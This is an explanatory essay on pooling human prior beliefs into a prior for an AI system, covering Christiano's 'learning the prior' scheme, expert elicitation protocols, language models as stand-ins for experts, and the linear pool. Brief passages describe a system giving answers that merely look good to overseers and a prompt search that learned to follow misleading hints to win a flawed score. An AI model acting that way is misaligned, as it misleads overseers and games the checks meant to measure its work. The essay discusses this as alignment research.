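# Combining many people's prior beliefs into one prior for an AI system

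## Why an AI system might be given human prior beliefs

A prior is how strongly a person or learning system believes each of several hypotheses before seeing a body of data. Anything that learns from data needs one, because data alone rarely settle which explanation is right. In most AI systems, nobody writes the prior down, and it results from the system's design and training. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have proposed learning the prior from people instead. But people disagree, so the proposal raises an older problem from statistics and philosophy called opinion pooling, which is how to combine several people's probabilities into a single set. A function that does this is called a pooling rule.

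### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Take a new infection and three hypotheses about how it mainly spreads: on surfaces, in droplets that soon fall to the ground, or through the air in particles fine enough to hang there. Suppose exactly one of the three is right. Person A gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Person B has the reverse opinion: 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Those are their priors. (The people and the numbers are invented.)

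Suppose investigators now report a cluster of cases among diners who sat far from the first patient. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of that report if the hypothesis is true. Say it is 0.1 for surfaces, 0.4 for droplets and 0.8 for air. These likelihoods need not sum to one, because each assumes a different hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the set of probabilities after the report. Each prior is multiplied by its likelihood, and each product is divided by the sum of all three so that the results sum to one.

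| Hypothesis | Likelihood | A's prior | A's product | A's posterior | B's prior | B's product | B's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.444 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Droplets | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.333 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.085 |
| Air | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.222 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.908 |

The report is eight times as probable under air as under surfaces, so it multiplies anyone's odds of air against surfaces by eight. A's odds rise from 1:16 to 1:2, and B's from 16:1 to 128:1. B's odds are 256 times A's both before and after the report. A still thinks surfaces are a more likely route than air, and would need four independent reports of this strength to become at least as confident in air as B is after one. With enough evidence the prior stops mattering much, but after a single report A and B still disagree about which route is more likely.

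All this assumes that A and B read the report in the same way. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the main pooling rules, Dietrich and List (2014) also assume that people may differ over priors but not over how strongly incoming information supports each hypothesis. Their model case is a set of rival hypotheses about a coin, with a run of tosses as the evidence, but the assumption is a strong one outside cases like this.

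### The prior inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Usually many different settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. The network's architecture, the random starting values of its weights and the optimisation method make training favour some of these settings over others. Researchers call this an inductive bias. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) reviews results on very wide networks, in which the architecture and starting values define a prior over functions before any training.

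*Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who studied such a prior directly. They drew random weights for a network that computes Boolean functions (from strings of zeros and ones to a single zero or one) and looked at which functions it computed. Functions with short descriptions appeared disproportionately often, and changing how the team drew the weights made little difference.

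A bias towards simplicity sounds harmless, and it may well explain why networks generalise at all. But that explanation presupposes that the simpler model is the better one, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, and sometimes it isn't. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a form of data compression. In their account a model p costs

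L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to write the model down, and the sum is the number of bits it takes to write down the correct labels y with the model's help. There is a prior in the first term. Picking the cheapest model amounts to picking the one with the highest posterior, if each model's prior is proportional to 2 to the power −L(p). Ten extra bits make a model about a thousand times less probable at the outset.

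L(p) stays the same however much data there is, while the sum grows with every example. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of water birds and land birds, and the water birds mostly appear in front of water. The rule "water in the background" takes few bits to describe and usually gives the right label. A rule about beaks and feathers takes more bits, so it has a lower total only when the dataset is large enough for its better predictions to make up the difference. With still more data, the lowest total may belong to an even more complicated model that relies on peculiarities of the places in the dataset and fails in new places. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colours and watermarks. As the dataset grew, the networks came to rely on different features, in the order the theory predicts. Collecting more data therefore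 doesn't always solve the problem. Most people would reject the background rule without seeing any data, because they know that being in front of water is not what makes a bird a water bird.

### The proposal: learning the prior

Ordinary training may produce the model with the smallest weights, or the one that the optimiser finds most easily. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, writes that neither comes close to what a person would ideally believe after absorbing the same data. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they can generalise in ways that people would not want. Christiano considers the bad generalisation a safety problem.

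*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed essay on the proposal, lays out the more speculative reasoning behind that judgement. People will ask future AI systems some questions whose answers nobody can check. On these questions, a system that answers accurately earns the same score as one that gives whatever answers look best to its overseers. The function that produces good-looking answers may be the simpler of the two, in which case a prior that favours simplicity would favour it.

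Christiano's remedy involves two datasets. D holds questions x with known answers y, such as old forecasts and how they turned out. D* holds new questions whose answers matter for planning. If both were small, a person could study D and then answer D* without any machine learning. If only D* were large, the person could answer a random sample of it, and a network could learn to imitate those answers on the rest. Because the sample is random, the network only has to generalize to questions of the same kind as those it trained on. The person has already done the risky part, which is applying the lessons of D to D*.

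The hard case is a dataset D with billions of examples, more than anyone could read. For this case, Christiano has the person read a text, Z, instead of the data. Z is a few pages of background material, with some models for extrapolating trends, some working assumptions, and estimates of important quantities.

1. People judge how plausible a candidate text is on its face. This gives Prior(Z).
2. People take the text for granted and state how probable an answer y is to a single question x. This gives P(y | x, Z).
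3. A network f learns to reproduce those forecasts, so that f(y | x, Z) can stand in for people across the whole of D.
4. An optimiser searches for the text Z* with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over all the examples in D.
5. People read Z* and answer a random sample of D*. Another network learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

The expression in step 4 is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the divisor, which is the same for every Z and so doesn't affect the search. It assumes that once a person has accepted Z, learning the answer to one question wouldn't change what they expect the answer to another to be. The posterior of Z is then proportional to Prior(Z) times the product of P(y | x, Z) over all the examples, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Apart from the sign, this is also the cost function of Marty and colleagues,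 with a human judgement of plausibility in place of the length of the model's description.

Christiano wants Z to express uncertainty instead of a single best guess. For example, a text might say that an infection's reproduction number is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. Prior(Z) then measures how far the text departs from the person's own prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses the single best text, on the grounds that nobody has written down a more elaborate version concretely, and the simpler version is enough to show where people's judgements enter.

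Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, gave the scheme its other name and its standard example. The task is to identify dog breeds from photographs, using labellers who know dogs but not the names of all the breeds. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs stand on grass. Two texts fit D equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", and a rule that calls the dog a husky if the bottom half of the picture has many white pixels. A network's architecture doesn't particularly favour the text about wolves, and a network that has learned the pixel rule will get the huskies on grass wrong. Even people who have never knowingly seen a husky find the pixel rule absurd.

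Suppose, for illustration, that people find the wolf text a thousand times as plausible as the pixel text. This gives the wolf text an advantage of log 1000, about 6.9, in the objective. If the two texts fit the photographs equally well, their sums cancel and the wolf text wins. But suppose ten of the huskies in D are odd-looking, and the pixel text makes the correct label twice as probable for each of them. That is a factor of 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, so the pixel text narrowly wins. The human prior gives the sensible hypothesis a fixed advantage, so it matters a good deal what number people use to express how absurd a hypothesis seems.

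### What remains unsolved

Finding Z is hard because text offers no gradient, the signal an optimiser uses to determine which way to adjust a network's weights. Christiano also requires the whole procedure to be competitive, meaning nearly as easy as training a network on D directly, because otherwise developers will do that instead. Both Christiano and Barnes suggest having people propose candidate texts and training a model to imitate their proposals. Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network plus written annotations, such as a note that a certain neuron responds to dog ears. People would then have to notice false annotations, even ones that fit the training photographs perfectly well, such as the label "husky detector" on a snow detector.

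Language models have since made searching over texts practical. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a second model's instructions based on the second model's attempts and their scores. Training the second model's weights instead took roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of that model. But in two of the three settings, the instructions found by the search did not fully match the score from weight training. A commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a forum post about the same work, saw "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no empirical work on that idea.

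The resemblance is only partial, because the search has no Prior(Z). Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used flawed scores. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint. The search found instructions to follow hints, and mostly stated them in plain English. Human judgement enters only after the search, when a model standing in for a human reader deletes the objectionable instructions. Deleting them lowered the flawed score and raised the score the researchers cared about. This is some evidence that readable texts let people apply their own sense of what is reasonable, though deleting a sentence is much easier than assigning a probability to a whole text.

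A person with a few pages of notes forecasts worse than a person who has practised on D for years, and perhaps much worse than a network trained on all of it. To go beyond human level, Christiano originally hoped to let Z grow into something like a library. Two AI models would debate what the library implies about a question, quoting short passages, and a person would judge the debate. In the discussion under the post, Christiano later backed away from this idea and came to expect that Z would have to look much more like the weights of the network it competes with.

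Prior(Z) is very hard to state when Z is large. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) gives an example in which four sentences describe a husky in almost the same words and a fifth says that tomatoes are usually red. Each sentence has a probability of 0.9. The probability that all four husky sentences are true is also about 0.9, because if one is true, the others almost certainly are too. Adding the tomato sentence lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. To judge a whole library, somebody would have to know how each statement depends on all the others.

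Asking people about pairs of statements does not solve this problem, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Consider the three events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of them happen together with probability 1/4, and so do all three. If the last event is changed to "2 or 3", any two still happen together with probability 1/4, but all three can never happen together. Somebody who knew only the probabilities of single events and pairs could not tell these cases apart.

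Commenters on Christiano's post also worried that the networks that imitate people have built-in priors. Christiano replied that this does little harm when training and use draw on the same pool of questions. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a network could still give catastrophic answers so rarely that none appear in training. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only average quality, and left rare failures to other methods. Barnes said in a podcast interview that she did not think they had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", only a direction that seemed right.

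### More than one human

Christiano refers to "the human" who supplies Prior(Z) and P(y | x, Z). Barnes gives more detailed steps for collecting judgements "from humans", but does not specify what to do when the humans disagree. Any real version would use many people, and a network that learns from all their answers will merge those answers in some way, even if nobody has chosen how.

The infection example shows that the search's result can depend on whose prior it uses. Suppose three candidate texts each assert one route of spread, and the report about the diners is the only data. With A's prior, the objective is −2.5 for the surfaces text and −3.2 for the air text, so the search returns surfaces. With B's prior, the values are −5.3 and −0.4, so the search returns air. People who took the winning text for granted would then make quite different forecasts about, say, whether opening windows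 will slow the infection. The example also simplifies matters by assuming that A and B agree on the likelihoods. In Christiano's scheme, people supply those too, as P(y | x, Z), so a full version has to combine opinions on both the prior and the likelihoods.

Dietrich and List do not think any one rule is right for every case. They pose three questions on which the choice depends.

A pooled opinion can be a compromise, which people use only when they speak for the group while keeping their own opinions, or a consensus, which they adopt as their own. A learned human prior looks like a compromise for the people whose beliefs went into it, because they still believe what they did before. It looks less like one for the AI system, which has no other opinion to fall back on and will update the pooled prior on everything it sees.

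A combined prior can aim to be accurate, to represent people fairly, or both. Christiano argues for a human prior on both grounds, saying that people's background beliefs lead to better predictions than a network's built-in preferences do and that people endorse those beliefs. But the two aims can conflict even when there are only two people. If B has spent twenty years studying how particles move in air and A has read a leaflet, an accurate prior would rely mainly on B's beliefs, while a fair one might weight both people equally. Dietrich and List hold that fairness can justify averaging the probabilities themselves (the linear pool) but that accuracy cannot, even if the more competent people get more weight.

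How to combine people's probabilities depends on whether they rely on the same information or each know things the others don't. Suppose that several climate experts all put the probability of some event at 0.9. If they have all read the same studies, the group's figure should also be 0.9. If each started much lower and reached 0.9 on separate evidence, the group has more evidence than any member, so its figure should be higher. When the goal is accuracy, Dietrich and List recommend averaging the logarithms of the probabilities (the logarithmic pool) if the information is shared, and multiplying the probabilities (the multiplicative pool) if it is private.

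This last question is hard to answer for a learned human prior. A's and B's opinions are priors only relative to the report about the diners, and each of them formed those opinions from earlier information, perhaps a hospital's advice on washing hands or a course in physics. If the reports that shaped B's opinion are also in D, the system will count them twice, once through B and once through the data. Real groups of raters also tend to share only some of their information. Some will have read the same newspaper and others not. Dietrich and List regard neither the logarithmic nor the multiplicative pool as justified when part of a group shares information that the rest lack. Combining those opinions requires a more complicated rule that accounts for who knows what.

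## How people's beliefs are elicited

A pooling rule needs numbers, but most people hold their beliefs as hunches. Elicitation is a procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, but few people who build statistical models use their methods. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to awkward software, techniques that suit only certain models, and the lack of a well-known success. Where elicitation is routine, as in parts of drug development, a few experts answer a few questions with a lot of help. A learned human prior would need far more answers, from people who get much less help.

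### One expert and one question

The facilitator, who runs the elicitation, begins by finding a question with a definite answer. Some quantities in a statistical model mean nothing outside that model, so an expert can hardly have a considered opinion about them. It is easier to ask about something one could in principle count, such as how many of 100 patients would test positive.

Even then, experts may answer a different question from the one asked, or the question itself may need to change. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes the drug company GSK's use of elicitation for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. Some experts stated the effect they hoped a drug would have instead of the one they expected. In one session about a trial in children, an expert pointed out that the drug was unlikely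 to help the patients the trial would recruit. The group had to agree on different patients before anyone could give a sensible prior.

The facilitator also trains the experts, usually with a practice question, because the standard questions are unusual. An expert may have to give a median, which the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and two quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability. In GSK's early sessions, some experts misunderstood these terms so badly that their answers implied U-shaped curves, with most of the probability at the two extremes. On review, these curves looked nothing like what the experts believed.

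Training helped but didn't fully solve the problem, and GSK came to prefer the roulette method, in which the expert places chips in bins that cover the possible values. With 20 chips, each one stands for 5% of the probability. Experts found this more intuitive, but many still built a symmetrical bell because years of statistics courses had taught them that a distribution should look like one.

Software then fits a smooth curve to the answers. Suppose an expert's median for the size of an outbreak is 30 cases, with quartiles at 20 and 45. A log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, matches all three values exactly. It also implies about a 5% chance of more than 80 cases, which the expert never stated. The facilitator reports such implications to the expert, who accepts them or changes the answers.

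Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, gave neurologists two ways to check their answers. They used software to combine two of an expert's answers into a third proportion, which the expert had not stated directly, and asked the expert whether it looked right. The software also drew 100 imaginary patients, coloured by the test results that the expert's medians implied.

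### How a question shapes its answer

Much of this care is a response to known biases. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, demonstrated several of them on people attending training courses. One demonstration used the 2011 census of England and Wales, in which 18.8 million people gave an answer other than "Christian" when asked their religion. Participants stated the probability that more than 8 million of these people were Muslims, and the probability that more than 2 million were. About 90 participants saw the 8 million question first, and about 90 saw the 2 million question first. On average, those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on both questions, and this held in all ten courses apart from a single reversal in one. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they are shown and don't move far enough away from it.

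How the options are divided also affects the probabilities people give. O'Hagan asked two groups how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One group gave the bottom category, "less than 60", an average probability of 0.077. The other group saw that category split in two and gave the two halves a total of 0.104. The sample was small, but the result fits an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) on reasons a car might fail to start. People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. In the infection example, a facilitator who split "surfaces" into door handles, cutlery and clothing would probably raise the total for surfaces without giving anyone new information. The roulette method seems exposed to this bias because someone has to choose the bins.

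Experts also tend to be overconfident. When researchers asked for ranges that should contain the truth 95% of the time, in some studies only about 65% of them did. O'Hagan thinks part of this may be an artefact, because researchers like to ask about quantities with surprising values. Another part seems to come from the request itself. O'Hagan asked people to imagine driving a taxi passenger to Heathrow on a Friday evening and to give an upper limit for the journey time. Some were asked for a limit they were 95% sure of, others for one they were "almost sure" of. The average first answer was about 90 minutes in both groups. People seem not to distinguish 95% from 99% when they judge something very likely.

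Changing the order of the questions can reduce anchoring. Facilitators often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess, so that people don't set those limits too close to their best guess. GSK's facilitators also prepare a dossier of the relevant evidence, which should help reduce availability bias, the habit of judging an event probable because examples come easily to mind.

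### What three protocols do with disagreement

O'Hagan lists further risks when experts work in a group: junior experts may defer to senior ones, forceful people may dominate whether or not they know the most, and groupthink may make the group too sure of its result because members are seeking agreement. Delphi, SHELF and IDEA are widely used protocols, or fixed procedures, for elicitation. They differ mostly in how much they let experts talk to each other.

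In the Delphi method, experts never meet. A facilitator collects their answers, sends everyone an anonymous summary, invites them to revise, and repeats the process. Anonymity protects junior experts from pressure by senior ones. The original method continues until the answers converge, but there is no agreed threshold for convergence. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers eliciting single values have required anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version needs no threshold because it stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the answers with a formula. In one application, three melanoma specialists gave probabilities, saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and revised their own answers, which were then averaged.

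Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, since an expert can move towards the group just to avoid standing out. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite critical reviews in which Delphi answers converged without necessarily improving. Improvement seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers. A questionnaire is also a poor way to discover that two people have interpreted the same question differently.

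In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts meet, and each commits to a private judgement before hearing the others. The facilitator then shows the curves fitted to these judgements and asks the experts to explain the differences. At the end, they have to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, not on what is true. An expert can therefore concede that the other side has a case without giving up a personal view, which reduces the influence of pride and vested interest. In Dietrich and List's terms, the result is a compromise, since the experts keep their own opinions.

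O'Hagan asks whose beliefs a pooled distribution represents. A mathematical average represents no particular person's beliefs, and a negotiated group view may not represent anyone's either. In SHELF, the distribution represents the beliefs of the imaginary observer. But SHELF still aims for agreement, so groupthink remains a danger, and sometimes the experts don't agree. When GSK's experts had deep and reasonable differences, the facilitators kept two or more priors and recorded the reasons for each. Dallow and colleagues advise against averaging in such cases, but find it acceptable when the experts' curves already overlap a good deal.

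IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". As Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes it, the organisers recruit a diverse group, and each member looks into the question and answers privately. For the probability of an event, each gives a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate. The members compare their answers and discuss the differences, as in SHELF, but then each gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these using a formula they choose. The members don't have to agree, so the final calculation includes even a lone dissenter's estimate, and decision makers can see how far apart the experts remained.

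The evidence for IDEA comes mainly from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants working with Hanea and colleagues in groups of about ten answered 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Hanea and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Most participants who changed their minds after discussion moved towards the right answer. Participants who posted more comments and shared more material had better scores.

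No control group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Keen participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with. People became more confident as well as more accurate after the discussion, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in these data, since people who gave narrow ranges were not reliably closer to the truth.

Discussion can turn what each person knows privately into something the whole group knows, which affects the choice of pooling rule. Hanea and colleagues report that the statistical dependence between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after the discussion. Either the participants had already been drawing on much the same information, or they didn't exchange enough to make a difference. Someone choosing a rule after a discussion would therefore still have to find out what each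 person knew.

### SHELF against Cooke's method

Williams and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct statistical comparison of SHELF with Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. Three consultants took part in March 2019, during preparations for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Two had helped write the trial's funding application. The consultants gave distributions for five quantities needed for the trial and for ten test questions about rates and diagnosis of the disease.

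The researchers scored every distribution on the test questions. To test Cooke's method fairly, they calculated the weights for each question from the other nine. They also included an equal-weight average.

| Source of the distributions | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
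| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

The squared error measures only the accuracy of the best guess. The other two scores measure the whole distribution and are better when an expert puts a lot of probability close to the truth. Cooke's method gave the most accurate best guesses, and SHELF gave the best distributions. The paper's abstract says that all three ways of combining experts beat every individual. This isn't quite right, because Expert 3's guesses had a smaller squared error than the equal-weight average.

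SHELF's lead is hard to interpret. The experts had already answered the ten questions alone, and in the SHELF meeting they answered them again after seeing the anonymous first answers, with a facilitator there to clear up confusion. Expert 1's first answers had been far from the others' only on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. Expert 1 moved towards the others in the meeting, so the problem may have been just the unfamiliar scale.

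Cooke's method could only penalise the mistake. For the quantities that mattered to the trial, it gave Expert 1 no weight and the other two experts weights of 0.52 and 0.48. If the researchers had left out those four questions, Expert 1 would have had a weight of 0.45, the largest of the three. A few minutes of conversation may have kept in an expert whom the formula excluded. This is a good argument for discussion, but it is little evidence about which method is better when everybody has understood the question.

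The SHELF distributions were also narrower than the others. The experts may have learned from each other or made each other overconfident, and ten questions are too few to tell which. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) later reviewed the choices that organisers face and the evidence behind them in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*. They hoped others would run well-powered, replicable experiments to fill the gaps.

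### From fifteen questions to millions

Each consultant in that study gave distributions for 15 quantities. At 15 per panel, a million hypotheses would take about 67,000 panels. In Christiano's scheme, a network would learn from a sample of people's judgements and predict the rest. The sample would still be large, and few of the raters would have a facilitator.

Most elicitation methods also deal with one quantity at a time. O'Hagan calls joint distributions over several quantities a challenge for all the leading protocols. A prior over long texts is a joint distribution over all the statements in them, so the problem with the husky sentences and the tomato sentence would recur throughout such texts.

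Very small probabilities may also be hard to elicit. A prior for an AI system has to give most hypotheses almost no probability, and the husky example showed that the size of these small probabilities matters. If people on a training course give the same journey time for "95% sure" and "almost sure", an untrained rater who says "one in a million" may mean little more than "no".

Comparing pairs avoids some of this. A rater who looks at the wolf text and the pixel text and picks the more plausible one doesn't need to know what a quartile is, and no number is there to act as an anchor. Sorting a million hypotheses this way would take roughly 20 million comparisons, which is a lot, though cheap ones. But choices alone give an order and not a distance. Nearly everybody will pick the wolf text, whether they find it a hundred times as plausible or a billion times. One way to recover a rough number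 is to compare a hypothesis with an event of known probability, for instance by asking whether the pixel text is more or less believable than ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Whether untrained people could do this consistently for hypotheses much less likely than that is doubtful. (Psychologists have also inferred priors without asking for judgements at all, for example from how a rhythm drifts as people reproduce it again and again.)

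### Language models as stand-ins for people

A language model is trained on far more text than any panel of experts could read, doesn't get fatigued, and will give an estimate for any quantity. In *Had enough of experts?* (2024), Selby, Iwashita and colleagues asked whether a model could replace the panel. The models they used are now long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but their methods for testing a prior are still useful.

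In an interview study, six psychology researchers gave priors for typical effects in their fields, and several models were then asked similar questions. For the size of a difference between two groups, most models centred their answers on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, and GPT-4 on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the researchers'. GPT-4 gave a symmetrical hump, while other models gave a lopsided version of the U shape that GSK's experts had produced by accident. Telling a model to play an expert in one subfield or another made no noticeable difference.

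In a second experiment, Selby and colleagues measured how confident the models' priors were. They asked for Beta distributions over 25 proportions, in fields from healthcare to marketing. A Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, which work roughly like counts of successes and failures already seen. Their sum roughly measures how much data the prior is worth. Llama models gave cautious priors, GPT models gave more confident ones, and a small Mistral model occasionally gave priors worth more than a thousand observations. Confidence varied more between models than between topics, so it depended more on which model was asked than on how much anyone knows about the subject.

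In the third experiment, language models gave prior distributions for December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities. Selby and colleagues counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed before it predicted better than the language model's prior. In many cases it needed only two, the smallest number it could work with, so those priors were practically useless. The language models did slightly better on large cities, which appear more often in the texts they learned from.

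Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, proposed a tidier system, in which a language model turns a written description into the parameters of a distribution and a logarithmic pool combines the results from several models. In a test with Gemini 2.5, the model returned a flat Beta distribution, with parameters 1 and 1, for a coin described as having no information available about it. For a coin that somebody was "quite confident" was fair, it returned 5 and 5, and for one strongly biased towards heads, 18 and 2. For a description of waiting times at a geyser, with shorter waits centred on 55 minutes and longer ones close to 80, it returned a curve with peaks at 55 and 80.

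In all these cases the prompt already contained the belief, so the experiments test whether a model can translate words into a distribution, not whether it knows anything about coins or geysers. Translation would still be useful, because untrained people could state their beliefs in ordinary language. But the fair coin suggests some caution, because a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 5 gives only about a 47% chance that the coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Few people who were quite confident that a coin was fair would accept that figure if a facilitator read it back to them.

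Huang also pooled two weak and opposing opinions about a coin, with variances of 0.062 and 0.054. The pooled prior has a variance of 0.059, so it is not broader than both opinions, as Huang described it. One might expect disagreement to produce a broader prior, but the width of this one doesn't reflect the disagreement.

In a much larger test, Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for a probability on each of 254 yes-or-no questions about real events. The questions came from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on what will happen. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They had to answer after brief thought and without searching the internet, so the results don't show what the models can do with more time and tools.

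The outcomes of many of these questions were public before some of the models finished training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended, and on 44% of those settled later. On a set of 208 questions, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher than the average of the ten large commercial models (lower is better). On 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, the gap was 9%. Most of the large models' apparent advantage on the older questions seems to have come from answers in their training data.

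On those 94 clean questions, the average of all 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. Every individual model also scored worse than 0.25. Averaging helps when errors are independent and cancel out, so the poor result suggests that these errors largely didn't. Douven gives no overall figure for how strongly the errors were correlated, but on the 208 questions, all five small models tended to give false statements higher probabilities than true ones. This would be unlikely if their errors were independent, so it suggests a shared tendency.

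Douven also trained two programs to combine the models' answers, using 160 older questions. The better one, a logistic regression, scored 0.241 on the clean questions. It gave the largest weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were relatively independent, and the weights were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined probability. Douven concludes that the benefit comes from differences between the models' errors.

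Some of the improvement may come from avoiding extreme probabilities. Douven found a formula that does nearly as well, scoring 0.243, using only the difference between Gemini Pro's answer and Claude Haiku's. Its probabilities always stay between 0.27 and 0.73, and with models this overconfident, staying close to 50% is already a large improvement.

Human traders did much better than the models on the 208 questions. The market price in August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, scored 0.132, and the models' average scored 0.266 (lower is better). An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues had found 12 models about as accurate as 925 human forecasters on 31 questions. Douven sees no conflict between the two results, because those forecasters each answered once and alone, whereas traders in a market watch each other and keep updating. A crowd of language models may be an adequate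 substitute for a quick survey, but it did not match people who react to one another. SHELF and IDEA are also designed to let people do this.

The contamination may be a more serious problem for a learned prior. The old forecasts and outcomes in Christiano's dataset D are the kind of material language models are trained on. If such a model supplied the prior, the system would count those outcomes twice, as it would any report that had already shaped a person's opinion. Using only data from after the model's training would avoid this, but D would then be far smaller than the billions of examples Christiano had in mind.

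## Averaging probabilities: the linear pool

The simplest way to combine people's probabilities is to average them. Statisticians call the result the linear pool, and Dietrich and List trace it to Stone's 1961 paper *The Opinion Pool*, or perhaps as far back as Laplace. Each person i gets a weight wᵢ, which can't be negative, and the weights sum to one. The pooled probability of an event X is

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X)

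With equal weights, averaging A's and B's probabilities from the infection example gives (0.80 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425 for surfaces, 0.15 for droplets and 0.425 for air. If B's weight rises to three quarters, the figures become 0.2375, 0.15 and 0.6125. The results always sum to one, so they don't need rescaling.

### Two requirements that only averages meet

The main theoretical argument for the linear pool starts from two requirements. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give to that event. Preservation of unanimity means that if everyone holds the same opinions, the pool matches them. Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that linear pools are the only rules that meet both requirements when there are at least three possible worlds (mutually exclusive ways things could be).

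The three routes of infection are enough to show why. Suppose everyone gives droplets a probability of zero. The pooled probability of droplets must then also be zero, because it would be zero if people agreed about everything, and their opinions about other events can't affect it. Each person gives "surfaces or droplets" the same probability as surfaces alone, and the pool must too, so the same function D must turn people's probabilities into the pooled probability for both events. Swapping the roles of surfaces and droplets shows that D must also apply to droplets.

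Now suppose people give positive probabilities to both routes, and let x and y be the lists of their probabilities for the two routes. The pooled probability of "surfaces or droplets" must be the sum of the pooled probabilities of the two routes, so D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions that satisfy this equation and never go below zero are weighted sums, and the weights must sum to one to satisfy unanimity. This argument doesn't work with only two possible worlds, where other rules, including the logarithmic pool, also meet both requirements.

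Eventwise independence also prevents someone who chooses which questions a group considers from changing the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list or removing it. McConway proved that this protection is equivalent to eventwise independence. The logarithmic pool lacks it. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes two people who agree that the probability of no rain is 0.5 but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses these. The logarithmic pool gives "no rain" 0.5 if the only options are rain and no rain, but about 0.515 if heavy and light rain are separate options. The linear pool gives 0.5 in both cases.

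But this protects only the calculation that combines people's answers. In O'Hagan's Olympic medals question, people gave a category more probability when they saw it split in two, so whoever chooses the categories can still influence the answers before that calculation.

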